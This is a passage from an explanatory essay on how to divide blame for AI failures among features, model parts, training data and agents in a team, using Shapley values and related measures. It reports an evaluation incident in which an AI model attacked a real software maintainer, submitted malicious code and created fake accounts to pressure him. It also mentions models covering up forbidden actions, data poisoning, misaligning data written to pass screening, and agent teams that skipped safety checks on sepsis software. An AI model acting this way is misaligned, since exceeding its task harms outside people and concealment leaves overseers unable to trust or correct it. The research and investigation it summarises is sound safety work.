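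x3 is relevant, because x2 and x3 together guarantee an output of 1 and neither does so alone. But it scores 0 because its contributions cancel. If we know that x1 is 1, learning that x3 is 1 lowers the expected output by 1/4, since the output then no longer depends on x1. If we know instead that x2 is 1, learning that x3 is 1 raises the expected output by 1/4. In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. They prove that such functions exist however many features there are.

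"Refutation" is too strong if we only want the average change in expected output, because the score of 0 is correct for that. It is fair as a warning to anyone who thinks a score of 0 means there is nothing to worry about. Under the null player axiom, a party that never matters gets a score of 0, but it doesn't follow that a party with a score of 0 never matters.

### Repairs since 2025

The critics have since proposed a repair that keeps the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the misleading scores solely to the choice of harm function and replaces that function. The new one gives a set of features a score of 1 if their known values are enough to guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise.

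For the three-feature counterexample, the sets that score 1 are {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} and all three features. This is the same table as for the deleted records, with x2 in the agent's place. The shares are therefore 2/3 for x2 and 1/6 each for x1 and x3, so the feature that had scored 0 now gets a share. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires that a feature score 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. The new function also works when the model outputs categories, which can't be averaged, instead of numbers.

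The repair still depends on a baseline, though, so the dispute between the two ways of filling in missing features remains. "Whatever values the others take" is itself a way of filling them in, and a strict one. If we allow every combination of inputs to the model that reads only x1, fixing x2 guarantees nothing about the output, so the shares are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. If we allow only the inputs that actually occur, fixing x2 guarantees the output just as fixing x1 does, and the shares are 1/2 each.

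*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, treats interventional and conditional filling as answers to different questions. Interventional filling suits debugging, because it shows how the prediction would change if someone changed an input. Conditional filling shows how much a feature tells us about the prediction in data like ours. The checklist includes naming the version used. This won't settle disputes, but it would let readers see when two explanations differ only because they answer different questions.

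### Neurons, attention heads and tools

The same method can divide a model's behaviour among its internal parts. The parties might be neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, or attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For an agent, they might be its memory, its planner and its tools. Leaving a part out, which researchers call ablation, means replacing its output with something else, and that replacement is the baseline.

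A made-up network adds the outputs of two components to get a score for deleting a file. One component always outputs 3. The other, a detector, outputs 4 when a file looks old and 0 when it doesn't. Half of all files look old. The current file looks old, so its score is 7.

| Replacement for a missing component | Constant component's share | Detector's share | Total divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 4 | 7 |
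| Its average output | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Its output for a file that looks new | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The constant component has either three-sevenths of the responsibility or none, depending on the row. The last row is the right one for explaining why the agent deleted this file and not a newer one. But if we want to know why the agent deletes files so readily, the constant component may be what needs fixing, and it shows up only in the first row.

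Researchers also disagree about what the parts are. Many have assumed that neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they train a second model to separate out cleaner "features" and study those. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was mostly a mistake and that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. In one well-known image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, is less confident about circuits, the groups of parts that carry out a computation together, and sees telling them apart as a deep source of confusion. The splitting problem applies here too, because a behaviour that belongs to one neuron on one account may belong to five features on another, which changes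 every other part's share.

A complete understanding of the network might settle the list of parts, but researchers are a long way from having one. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that researchers at the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand a model with 32 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but none larger. They have put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters and haven't fully understood it.

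The large laboratories have also changed their plans. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

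Some of that work is forensic. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey wants to find the root causes. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision. They can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the model again, without listing every neuron or assigning any of them a share. But they would need to change suspected causes together as well as one at a time, or they could wrongly rule out two faults that each hide the other, as the monitor's and the reviewer's do.

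## Training data as a party to the failure

When flawed training data and over-broad permissions replaced the agent on the list of parties, the data counted as one party. But a dataset may contain thousands of examples from dozens of suppliers. Data valuation, the branch of machine learning that scores training data, treats each example or each dataset as a party. A coalition's value depends on how a model behaves after training on that coalition alone. If the harm is deleting old records without permission, v(S) could be the fraction of test tasks in which an agent deletes them without permission after training on S, minus the fraction before that training. The baseline for a dataset is usually training without it.

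Ghorbani and Zou (2019) brought the Shapley value into this field in *Data Shapley*. They wanted to measure how useful data is, so they defined V(S) as the performance of a model trained on S, such as its accuracy on test questions. An example's value is its Shapley value in that game, up to a constant. They contrasted this with the leave-one-out score, V(D) − V(D without i), which applies the but-for test to data by measuring the performance lost when example i is removed from the full dataset D.

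Like the but-for test, leave-one-out scoring also handles overdetermination poorly. Suppose two datasets each contain enough bad examples to teach the agent to delete old records. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, as Suzy and Billy did.

### Too many models to train

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires v(S) for every coalition S, and each v(S) means training another model. Ten datasets already form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, and 6,000 separate examples form far more than anyone could list. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) says that both Shapley values and leave-one-out scores take too much computation to be practical, even for small models.

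The simplest shortcut is to sample some orders or coalitions at random, train a model for each and average the results. This works for simple classifiers that train quickly, but training a large language model tens of thousands of times is infeasible.

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how a behaviour φ would change if one example z counted very slightly more in training:

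influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the model's error on z, which lists how much that error changes with each of the model's parameters. The matrix H describes the curvature of the total training error, and its inverse converts the gradient into an estimated shift in the trained parameters. The term ∇φ converts that shift into a change in behaviour. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) scaled it up to language models with 52 billion parameters.

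Influence functions describe a tiny change to the full dataset, so they are closer to leave-one-out scores than to Shapley values, though they don't match leave-one-out retraining exactly. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues in which practical influence calculations track a different quantity that is meaningful even when it differs from the leave-one-out result.

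Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, took a third route. Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the parameters using a batch of examples. They treat each step as its own game, in which the value of a coalition is the change in the model's error on some chosen test data if only that coalition's examples had contributed to the step. Additivity then lets them add up an example's shares over all the steps. For small steps, its share in one step is approximately

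−η ∇ℓ(test) · ∇ℓ(z)

where η is the size of the step. The share is negative, meaning that z reduces the error, when z pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps on the test data.

This takes almost no more computation than ordinary training. But under the approximation, each example adds the same amount whichever others are in the batch. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the leave-one-out score are then identical, and two duplicate examples each get full credit. A more exact version includes a term for interactions between examples, which lowers the scores of duplicates but roughly doubles the training time. Neither version estimates what would have happened if an example had been left out from the start, because every step begins from the parameters that the whole dataset had produced by then.

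The scores were still useful for cleaning data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on part of the Pile, a public collection of text, and found that about 16 per cent of the pieces of text had made the model worse. When they removed those pieces and retrained the model, it reached the same error in around 25 per cent fewer steps.

### Choosing what to remove

Engineers usually want these scores to decide which data to remove. But for two datasets, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both assign 1/2 to each, whether either dataset alone is enough to cause the harm or the harm requires both. Removing one dataset prevents the harm only if the harm requires both.

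Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Suppose someone must predict which of two datasets would train the better model, knowing only each example's Shapley value. Whatever method they use has one worst-case chance of being right when the first dataset is at least as good, and another when the second is better. These two chances add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin. The proof also covers leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf index.

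Their example has three clients with three kinds of data among them, A, B and C. In one case, each client holds a different kind. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both hold A and B, and client 3 holds C. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, although clients 1 and 2 make as good a pair as clients 1 and 3 only in the first case. In the second, clients 1 and 2 hold the same data and lack C.

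The theorem applies when nothing is known about the harm function, but in practice people often know something. Wang, Yang and colleagues show that the scores pick the best data if every bad example is at least as harmful as every good one, whatever other examples it is combined with. Mislabelled examples mostly behave like this. In their experiments with simple classifiers, choosing data by Shapley value did about as well as choosing at random when the labels were clean, and matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections when they had flipped many of the labels.

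### Scores that change between runs

Training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so the same dataset can produce different models. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured how much this matters. They scored images from a standard collection five times, changing only the random seed, and calculated the correlation between the resulting rankings of 20 of the images, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

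| Score | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.856 |

The difference comes from how each measure weights coalitions. With twenty parties, the Shapley value puts 1/20 of its weight on what a party adds to the empty coalition and another 1/20 on what it adds to all nineteen others, so one lucky or unlucky training run for either case can change the ranking. The Banzhaf index weights all 524,288 coalitions equally, so no single run matters much. Wang and Jia proved that, among measures that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency, the Banzhaf index tolerates the largest worst-case errors before it reverses a ranking.

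Giving up efficiency matters little when the purpose is to find bad data, since only the ranking is used. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf index did better than the Shapley value on eight, worse on four and the same on one. On a fraud dataset it did clearly worse, scoring 0.47 against the Shapley value's 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

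*f-INE* (2025) measures an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish training runs that included the example from runs that didn't. *MAGIC* (2025) fixes the random choices in training, so that any change in the model must come from the data. Fixing them is closer to what an accident investigator wants, because the harm came from one particular model, not from the average of all the models the same data might have produced.

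### Results on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to the approximations it uses, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

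More recent results are better, at least for behaviour that researchers have planted. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and traced bad answers back to the harmful examples with nearly perfect precision. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a subtler example in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In it, the assistant raises safety concerns but then complies with a harmful request. Two attribution methods ranked this example highly, while a search for similar text missed it.

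Influence scores for a single answer tend to pick out training examples that merely share its wording, so Kowal and colleagues instead measured influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". They tested this on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and found that removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining weakened the trait every time. A much simpler score based on the same direction took 57 seconds per thousand examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, and often did about as well.

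The most informative experiment for dividing blame is by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to a set of 44 questions were misaligned. Then they removed a fifth of the data in different ways and retrained 12 times for each:

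| Data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

So the scores carry information, though most of the problem remained after the worst fifth of the advice was removed. Paulo and colleagues also found that training on a random 5 per cent of the data (295 examples) misaligned the model slightly more than training on the full set. The misalignment was therefore heavily overdetermined. If we simplify by dividing the data into twenty parcels, any one of which is enough to misalign the model, every parcel has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/20.

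The Banzhaf index does badly here. A parcel makes a difference only when the other nineteen are all absent, which is one coalition in 524,288, so the twenty parcels together get about 0.00004 of the blame. The index is stable because it weights all coalitions equally, but for the same reason it assigns almost no blame for harm that a small amount of data can cause. For this sort of failure I would use the Shapley value, even though its ranking is less steady.

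Training examples with low influence scores can still be harmful. Paulo and colleagues found that a model trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned. Those examples made little difference in the full dataset because it contained so much other bad advice, much as the reviewer's inattention made no difference while the monitor was broken. The scores also depended on the model. For two of their three datasets, scores from different models sometimes correlated negatively, while scores from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A supplier's share of the blame could therefore change if the customer trained a different model.

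Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that removing one experience can change what the learner does next, and so change the rest of its training data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to identify the attempts that had taught a model a behaviour. In one test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two gradient-based scores reached 0.669 and 0.652, while ranking the attempts by the probability the model assigned to its own text reached 0.724. After a correction for this probability, the gradient scores' remaining success varied with the random seed.

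Retraining is the natural way to check all of these scores, but it has its own errors. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) lists their sources as randomness in training, randomness in the attribution method and the limited number of subsets that are practical to test.

### When the behaviour is rare

Much of this evidence concerns test accuracy or behaviour found in a large fraction of answers, but many of the failures that worry safety researchers are much rarer. Paulo and colleagues collected 440 answers from each model, which is plenty for measuring a behaviour that occurs in 45 per cent of answers. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers would be absent from about 64 per cent of samples that size. Estimating v(S) for rare behaviour therefore takes far more testing, which has to be repeated for every coalition.

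Averages can also hide harm. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) shows that some training examples drastically change the spread of results across training runs without necessarily changing the mean. Suppose that, without a certain dataset, every training run yields a model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time. With it, 99 runs in 100 yield a model that never misbehaves, and the other yields one that always does. The average is 1 per cent either way, so a harm function based on the average gives the dataset a marginal contribution of 0. If v(S) is instead the chance of getting a model that misbehaves more than 5 per cent of the time, that chance is 1 per cent with the dataset and 0 without it, so the dataset accounts for all of it.

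Valuation within a single run also requires someone to choose the test data before training starts. This is easy if the aim is to measure accuracy, but awkward for a failure nobody has thought of. Developers can instead save copies of the model during training and estimate the scores afterwards, which seems a sensible precaution for any model that might later need an investigation.

### Clean data that completes the harm

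Bad training examples are easiest to find when they cause harm regardless of the other data in the training set, but some cause harm only in combination with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned training data with little effect on its own can give a model a hidden bad behaviour when clean data is added. They saw this in language models and in a small image classifier. Their language models were small and they constructed the poisoned data themselves, so how often this happens by accident is unknown.

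In the simplest version, neither the poisoned data nor the clean data does any harm alone, but together they cause all of it. Each dataset adds the whole harm if it is added second, so the Shapley value gives the clean data half the blame. Leave-one-out scores give each dataset the full blame, so the total is twice the harm, as can also happen with the but-for test.

The poisoned data's share of one half also depends on how many clean datasets there are. If there are two, and either would have completed the harm, the poisoned data gets 2/3 and each clean dataset gets 1/6. This is the same table as for the deleted records, with the poisoned data in the agent's place. If the harm needs four clean datasets as well as the poisoned one, each of the five gets 1/5, so the clean data gets four-fifths of the blame.

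An equal split between the poisoner and the supplier of the clean data is a reasonable description of how the model learned the behaviour. It is an absurd way to assign blame, because the clean supplier delivered exactly what it should have. The shares are equal because symmetry takes no account of fault and each delivery is compared with delivering nothing. If each is instead compared with delivering sound data, the clean supplier gets no blame and the poisoner gets all of it.

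Clean data doesn't always contribute to the failure in this way. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a roughly constant amount of poisoned data compromised models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on far more clean data. If the poison is enough to cause the failure by itself, the clean data is a null player and gets 0 under either baseline. Only experiments on the mixture can distinguish the two cases, and Clarke and colleagues warn that checking a dataset in isolation may miss effects that emerge after mixing.

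### The supplier and the screener

AI developers screen training data before they use it, so a harmful dataset that gets through has passed someone's inspection. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such screening by instructing a Claude model to write data that would pass a screen similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still misalign a small research model. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The test was deliberately one-sided, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences.

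Suppose a supplier sells data like this, the developer's screen passes it, and the trained model does harm. If a proper screen would have caught the data, the harm required both failures, so the supplier and the screener get 1/2 each. If even the best available screen would have passed the data, using it would not have prevented the harm, so the supplier gets 1 and the screener gets 0.

The experiment helps the screener on this point, since it shows that harmful data can pass a serious screen. But it also makes this weakness public, so a developer who now relies on screening alone, without testing the trained model, will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known.

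A supplier who wrote data to do harm should be held responsible for it, however weak the screening was. Responsibility is harder to assign when a supplier checked its data carefully and sold it in good faith. If the harm appears only after mixing, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, that supplier could not have found it because it never saw the other data. The developer chose the mixture and could have tested the resulting model, so it should bear most of the responsibility for a harmful combination that went undetected.

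## Agents acting in sequence and in teams

A supplier and a screener each act once, in a known order, but teams of AI agents interact in more complicated ways. One agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write code, each responding to what the others have produced, so an early mistake can reappear at many later steps. When such a team fails, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Automated failure attribution uses a language model to find this out, because reading long logs by hand is slow and expensive.

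### The decisive error

Most of this research looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i and let the agents carry on from there. The step to find is then

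i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

and the agent at fault is the one that acted at step i*. This is the but-for test applied to single steps, plus a rule for choosing among the steps that pass it. For the deleted records, only the agent's command passes, so the agent gets all of the responsibility.

The definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The first methods gave a language model the log and asked it to identify them. On long logs these methods often scored below 10 per cent, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own method did much better by first working out which steps depended on which and then tracing the failure backwards.

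Newer models have largely caught up with that method without any such help. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several of them directly. The long logs average 29 steps and the short ones 9:

| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' causal graph | 78% | 29% | 77% | 52% |
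| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs and 63 short ones. Liao and colleagues report beating the previous best step-level scores by 3.45 percentage points on long logs and 4.40 on short ones, but the benchmark is so small that these gains amount to fewer than ten more correct answers. The best methods now usually find the right agent, but they still miss the right step in most of the long logs.

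Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models fail at this because they lack the information. They took seven small open models and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out the failing step. With Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14 per cent of the short logs, while a probe found it in 48 per cent, about as often as the much larger models in the table. On long logs the figures were 7 and 29 per cent. They recovered some of the difference by strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer. However, the probes had learned from logs with the right answers marked, and the prompted models had not, so some of the gap may come from the probes learning the annotators' habits. Nobody has shown that the same gap exists in the largest models.

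Incomplete logs also cause some of the errors. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the input it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, attribution accuracy fell from 66 to 54 per cent for agents and from 30 to 17 per cent for steps.

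### When no single step is to blame

Better logs and better models can't help identify the decisive error when there isn't one. Suppose a team has to report a town's average income in dollars. The search agent copies the figure for the wrong town, and then the coding agent uses the wrong exchange rate. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong answer, so neither step is a decisive error and the formula has no steps to take the minimum over. This is another case of overdetermination, which is not unusual in a long run by fallible agents. An annotator who has to mark one step in every log needs another rule for such cases.

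The opposite problem arises when correcting any one of several steps would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues describe a run that failed because the answer broke a requirement about a five-minute walk. The failure appeared at step 19, but it could have come from the coordinating agent at step 14 or the web-browsing agent at step 16. If correcting either step would have prevented the failure, the "earliest" rule assigns all the blame to the coordinator. The rule is reasonable for deciding where to start debugging, but using it to divide responsibility rewards agents for acting late.

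Chen and colleagues instead define the step at fault as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the run is still recoverable until the checker misses the mistake, so the checker is at fault. Under the decisive-error rule, the agent that invented the fact would be at fault.

The two definitions also disagree about the deleted records. Until the monitor fails to flag the command, the oversight could still save the records if everyone did their jobs. Without a flag, the reviewer can do nothing. Chen and colleagues' rule therefore assigns the whole loss to the monitor, which has no share under the decisive-error rule and a 1/6 share under the Shapley value. This result depends on assuming that later parties would do their jobs. If we went by what the reviewer would actually have done, the loss was already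 inevitable when the agent issued the command.

This definition at least gives an answer for the income report. The search agent is to blame, because its mistake came first and made failure inevitable. But the coding agent gets no blame, even though a developer who repaired only the search agent would then get a wrong figure for the right town.

Even with an agreed definition, someone has to establish what a correction would have done. Liao and colleagues ask a language model to judge whether a minimal repair would have rescued the run, and the annotators of Who&When relied on their own judgment. Chen and colleagues tested reruns from the suspected step, which raised step-level accuracy from 30 to 33 per cent. Reruns are better evidence, but agents behave differently each time. If a team succeeds at a task in 40 per cent of attempts, a failed run restarted from a harmless early step could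 succeed about 40 per cent of the time with no correction. A fair test needs many reruns with the correction and many without it.

### Shapley values for single actions

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility among all the actions in a run instead of picking one. They wanted to explain events such as market crashes in simulated economies, stock markets and social networks populated by language-model agents. Each party is one agent's action at one time step. To find v(S), they rerun the simulation, keep the actions in S as they were, replace all the others with actions experts have marked as safe, and measure the resulting risk.

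If each action counts as a separate party, four agents acting five times each make 20 parties and more than a million coalitions. Tang and colleagues sampled instead of evaluating every coalition, and found that 1,000 samples usually gave a pattern of shares very close to the exact one. They added up the shares by time step and by agent. In the simulated economies, most of the risk had built up early, when an average of 46 to 79 per cent of the time before the event remained, depending on the model. In the markets and social networks, it mostly arose shortly before the event. A small subset of the agents typically accounted for most of the risk.

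This method handles the income report well, giving each of the two mistakes 1/2. But it requires a simulator that can run thousands of times, and replaying actions exactly can produce odd results. Suppose a planner leaves the five-minute walk requirement out of its instructions. The searcher, which could have checked the original request, follows the instructions and picks somewhere too far away. The run still fails if we correct the planner but force the searcher to repeat its old search, while correcting the searcher makes the run succeed whatever the planner did. The searcher therefore gets all the responsibility for the failure, even though it was following bad instructions.

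Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame*, propose a more natural kind of rerun. They would replay the log up to the first turn of an agent that is outside the coalition, then let the remaining agents write new messages while that agent follows a baseline. With competent agents as the baseline, a corrected planner would lead the searcher to search properly, and the two would share responsibility equally:

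| Method | Planner | Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, old actions repeated exactly | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, agents respond afresh | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row seems the fairest, because it keeps the searcher's way of working and not just the words it produced. But Yang and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they would use the Shapley value only to share credit for successful runs. For failures, they return to finding the first error and give some reward to agents that try to repair it.

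Adding up the blame for each agent's actions also brings back the problem of splitting parties. Suppose agent A proposes a ruinous trade and agent B approves it, and both are necessary for the loss. Each gets 1/2. If A proposes the trade twice and either proposal would have been enough, the three actions give the same table as the deleted records. B's approval gets 2/3 and A's proposals get 1/6 each, so A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because it proposed the trade twice. Anyone using such totals to decide which agent to restrict should also calculate them with each agent as a single party.

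### Forward and backward responsibility

Some researchers avoid reruns by working from a complete model of what a system can do. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues distinguish forward responsibility, which depends only on each part's power over what could happen, from backward responsibility, which also depends on what happened in a particular run.

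Their example is a railway with three switches. The first sends a train to the second or the third, and each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line, where it crashes. Any two switches together can keep the train safe whatever the other one does, but no switch can do so alone, so each has a forward share of 1/3.

Now suppose the train went from the first switch to the second and crashed. The second switch could have prevented this alone. The first could have sent the train to the third switch instead, but nobody knows what the third would have done. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues calculate the backward shares under both assumptions:

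| | First switch | Second switch | Third switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Backward, if the third switch would have caused a crash | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Backward, if it would have sent the train safely on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the pessimistic case, the third switch gets a 1/6 share although the train never reached it. It gets this share because the first switch could have avoided the crash only with the third one's help. That could help a designer decide which switches to make more reliable, but it would be a strange reason to charge the third switch's operator for the crash.

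Baier and colleagues prove that, in the optimistic version, every state of the system that could have prevented the failure on its own gets the same Shapley share, and all other states get 0. This amounts to assuming that everything off the recorded path would have gone well, finding the but-for causes under that assumption, and splitting the total equally among them. The optimistic version is much quicker to calculate than the pessimistic one.

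Neither version requires running the system again, but both require a list of its states and the possible moves from each one. Engineers have such lists for many conventional systems. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) used a faster version of the method to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory. A language-model agent can respond with almost any text, so an investigator studying a team of these agents would first have to simplify the possibilities drastically, and the shares of blame would depend on the simplifications chosen.

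Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to systems that involve chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second would have failed with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib assume that cars outside the coalition do whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking:

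| Cars that act as they actually did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. These add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both had braked, and nobody is blamed for it. This is sensible for blame, but if compensation followed the same shares, it would cover only 88 per cent of an injured person's costs.

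The first car gets the larger share because braking would have been more likely to work for it. If it had been as bad at stopping as the second, each car's share would have been 0.32, so worse tyres would have halved the first car's responsibility. To avoid rewarding owners for neglecting their cars, the model would have to count the choice of tyres as part of their conduct. The method also requires every probability in advance. For AI agents, those would have to come from many test runs, so the method doesn't remove the need for experiments.

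### Replaying a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has carried out the most detailed replay so far of an AI agent's misconduct. In July 2026, it was testing models' hacking skills on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at one challenge. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among 43 runs of the company's Mythos 5 model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for public models were off.

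Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", so it might have attacked because it wrongly concluded that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and added facts to the summary it was working from, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let it continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

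After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a party believed, so a sincere belief that the maintainer was simulated would reduce it. The replays weaken this possible excuse because they suggest that correcting the belief would not have stopped the attack. The explicit ban made far more difference, so the instructions may also be partly responsible, but the ban came on top of the 16 other additions and its separate effect is unclear.

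How blame is divided between the model and its evaluator depends mostly on conditions that the replays didn't vary. If the harm is an attack on a real person, a sealed network would have prevented it whatever the model did. The model would also have prevented it by keeping to its task, even with internet access. Each is a but-for cause, so each gets half the blame. A sealed network is a fair baseline for the evaluator, since AISI (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm however models behave. But Järviniemi and colleagues kept the safety filters off throughout, so their replays can't show whether those filters would have stopped the attack.

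Listing the model and its developer as separate parties would cut the evaluator's share of the blame from 1/2 to 1/3, with the model and the developer also getting 1/3 each. This would be a mistake unless the developer did something else that mattered, such as agreeing to a test without filters. The developer's main contribution is the model it trained, so listing both would count that contribution twice.

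The replays with other models show how much the baseline matters. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. If we compared Mythos 5 with a typical rival that would also have attacked, nearly all the responsibility would shift to the evaluator. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. It is a doubtful stand-in for a model that reliably keeps to its task, because it may have behaved better in the replay than it would have in the original run.

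### When checking is nobody's job

Teams of agents can fail without any agent taking a harmful action like the one investigators could point to in the AISI incident. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the experiment measured which one the agents compromised. In some runs a single agent did the work, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

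The teams' software usually missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. Two other models showed gaps of only 1 and 5 points. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

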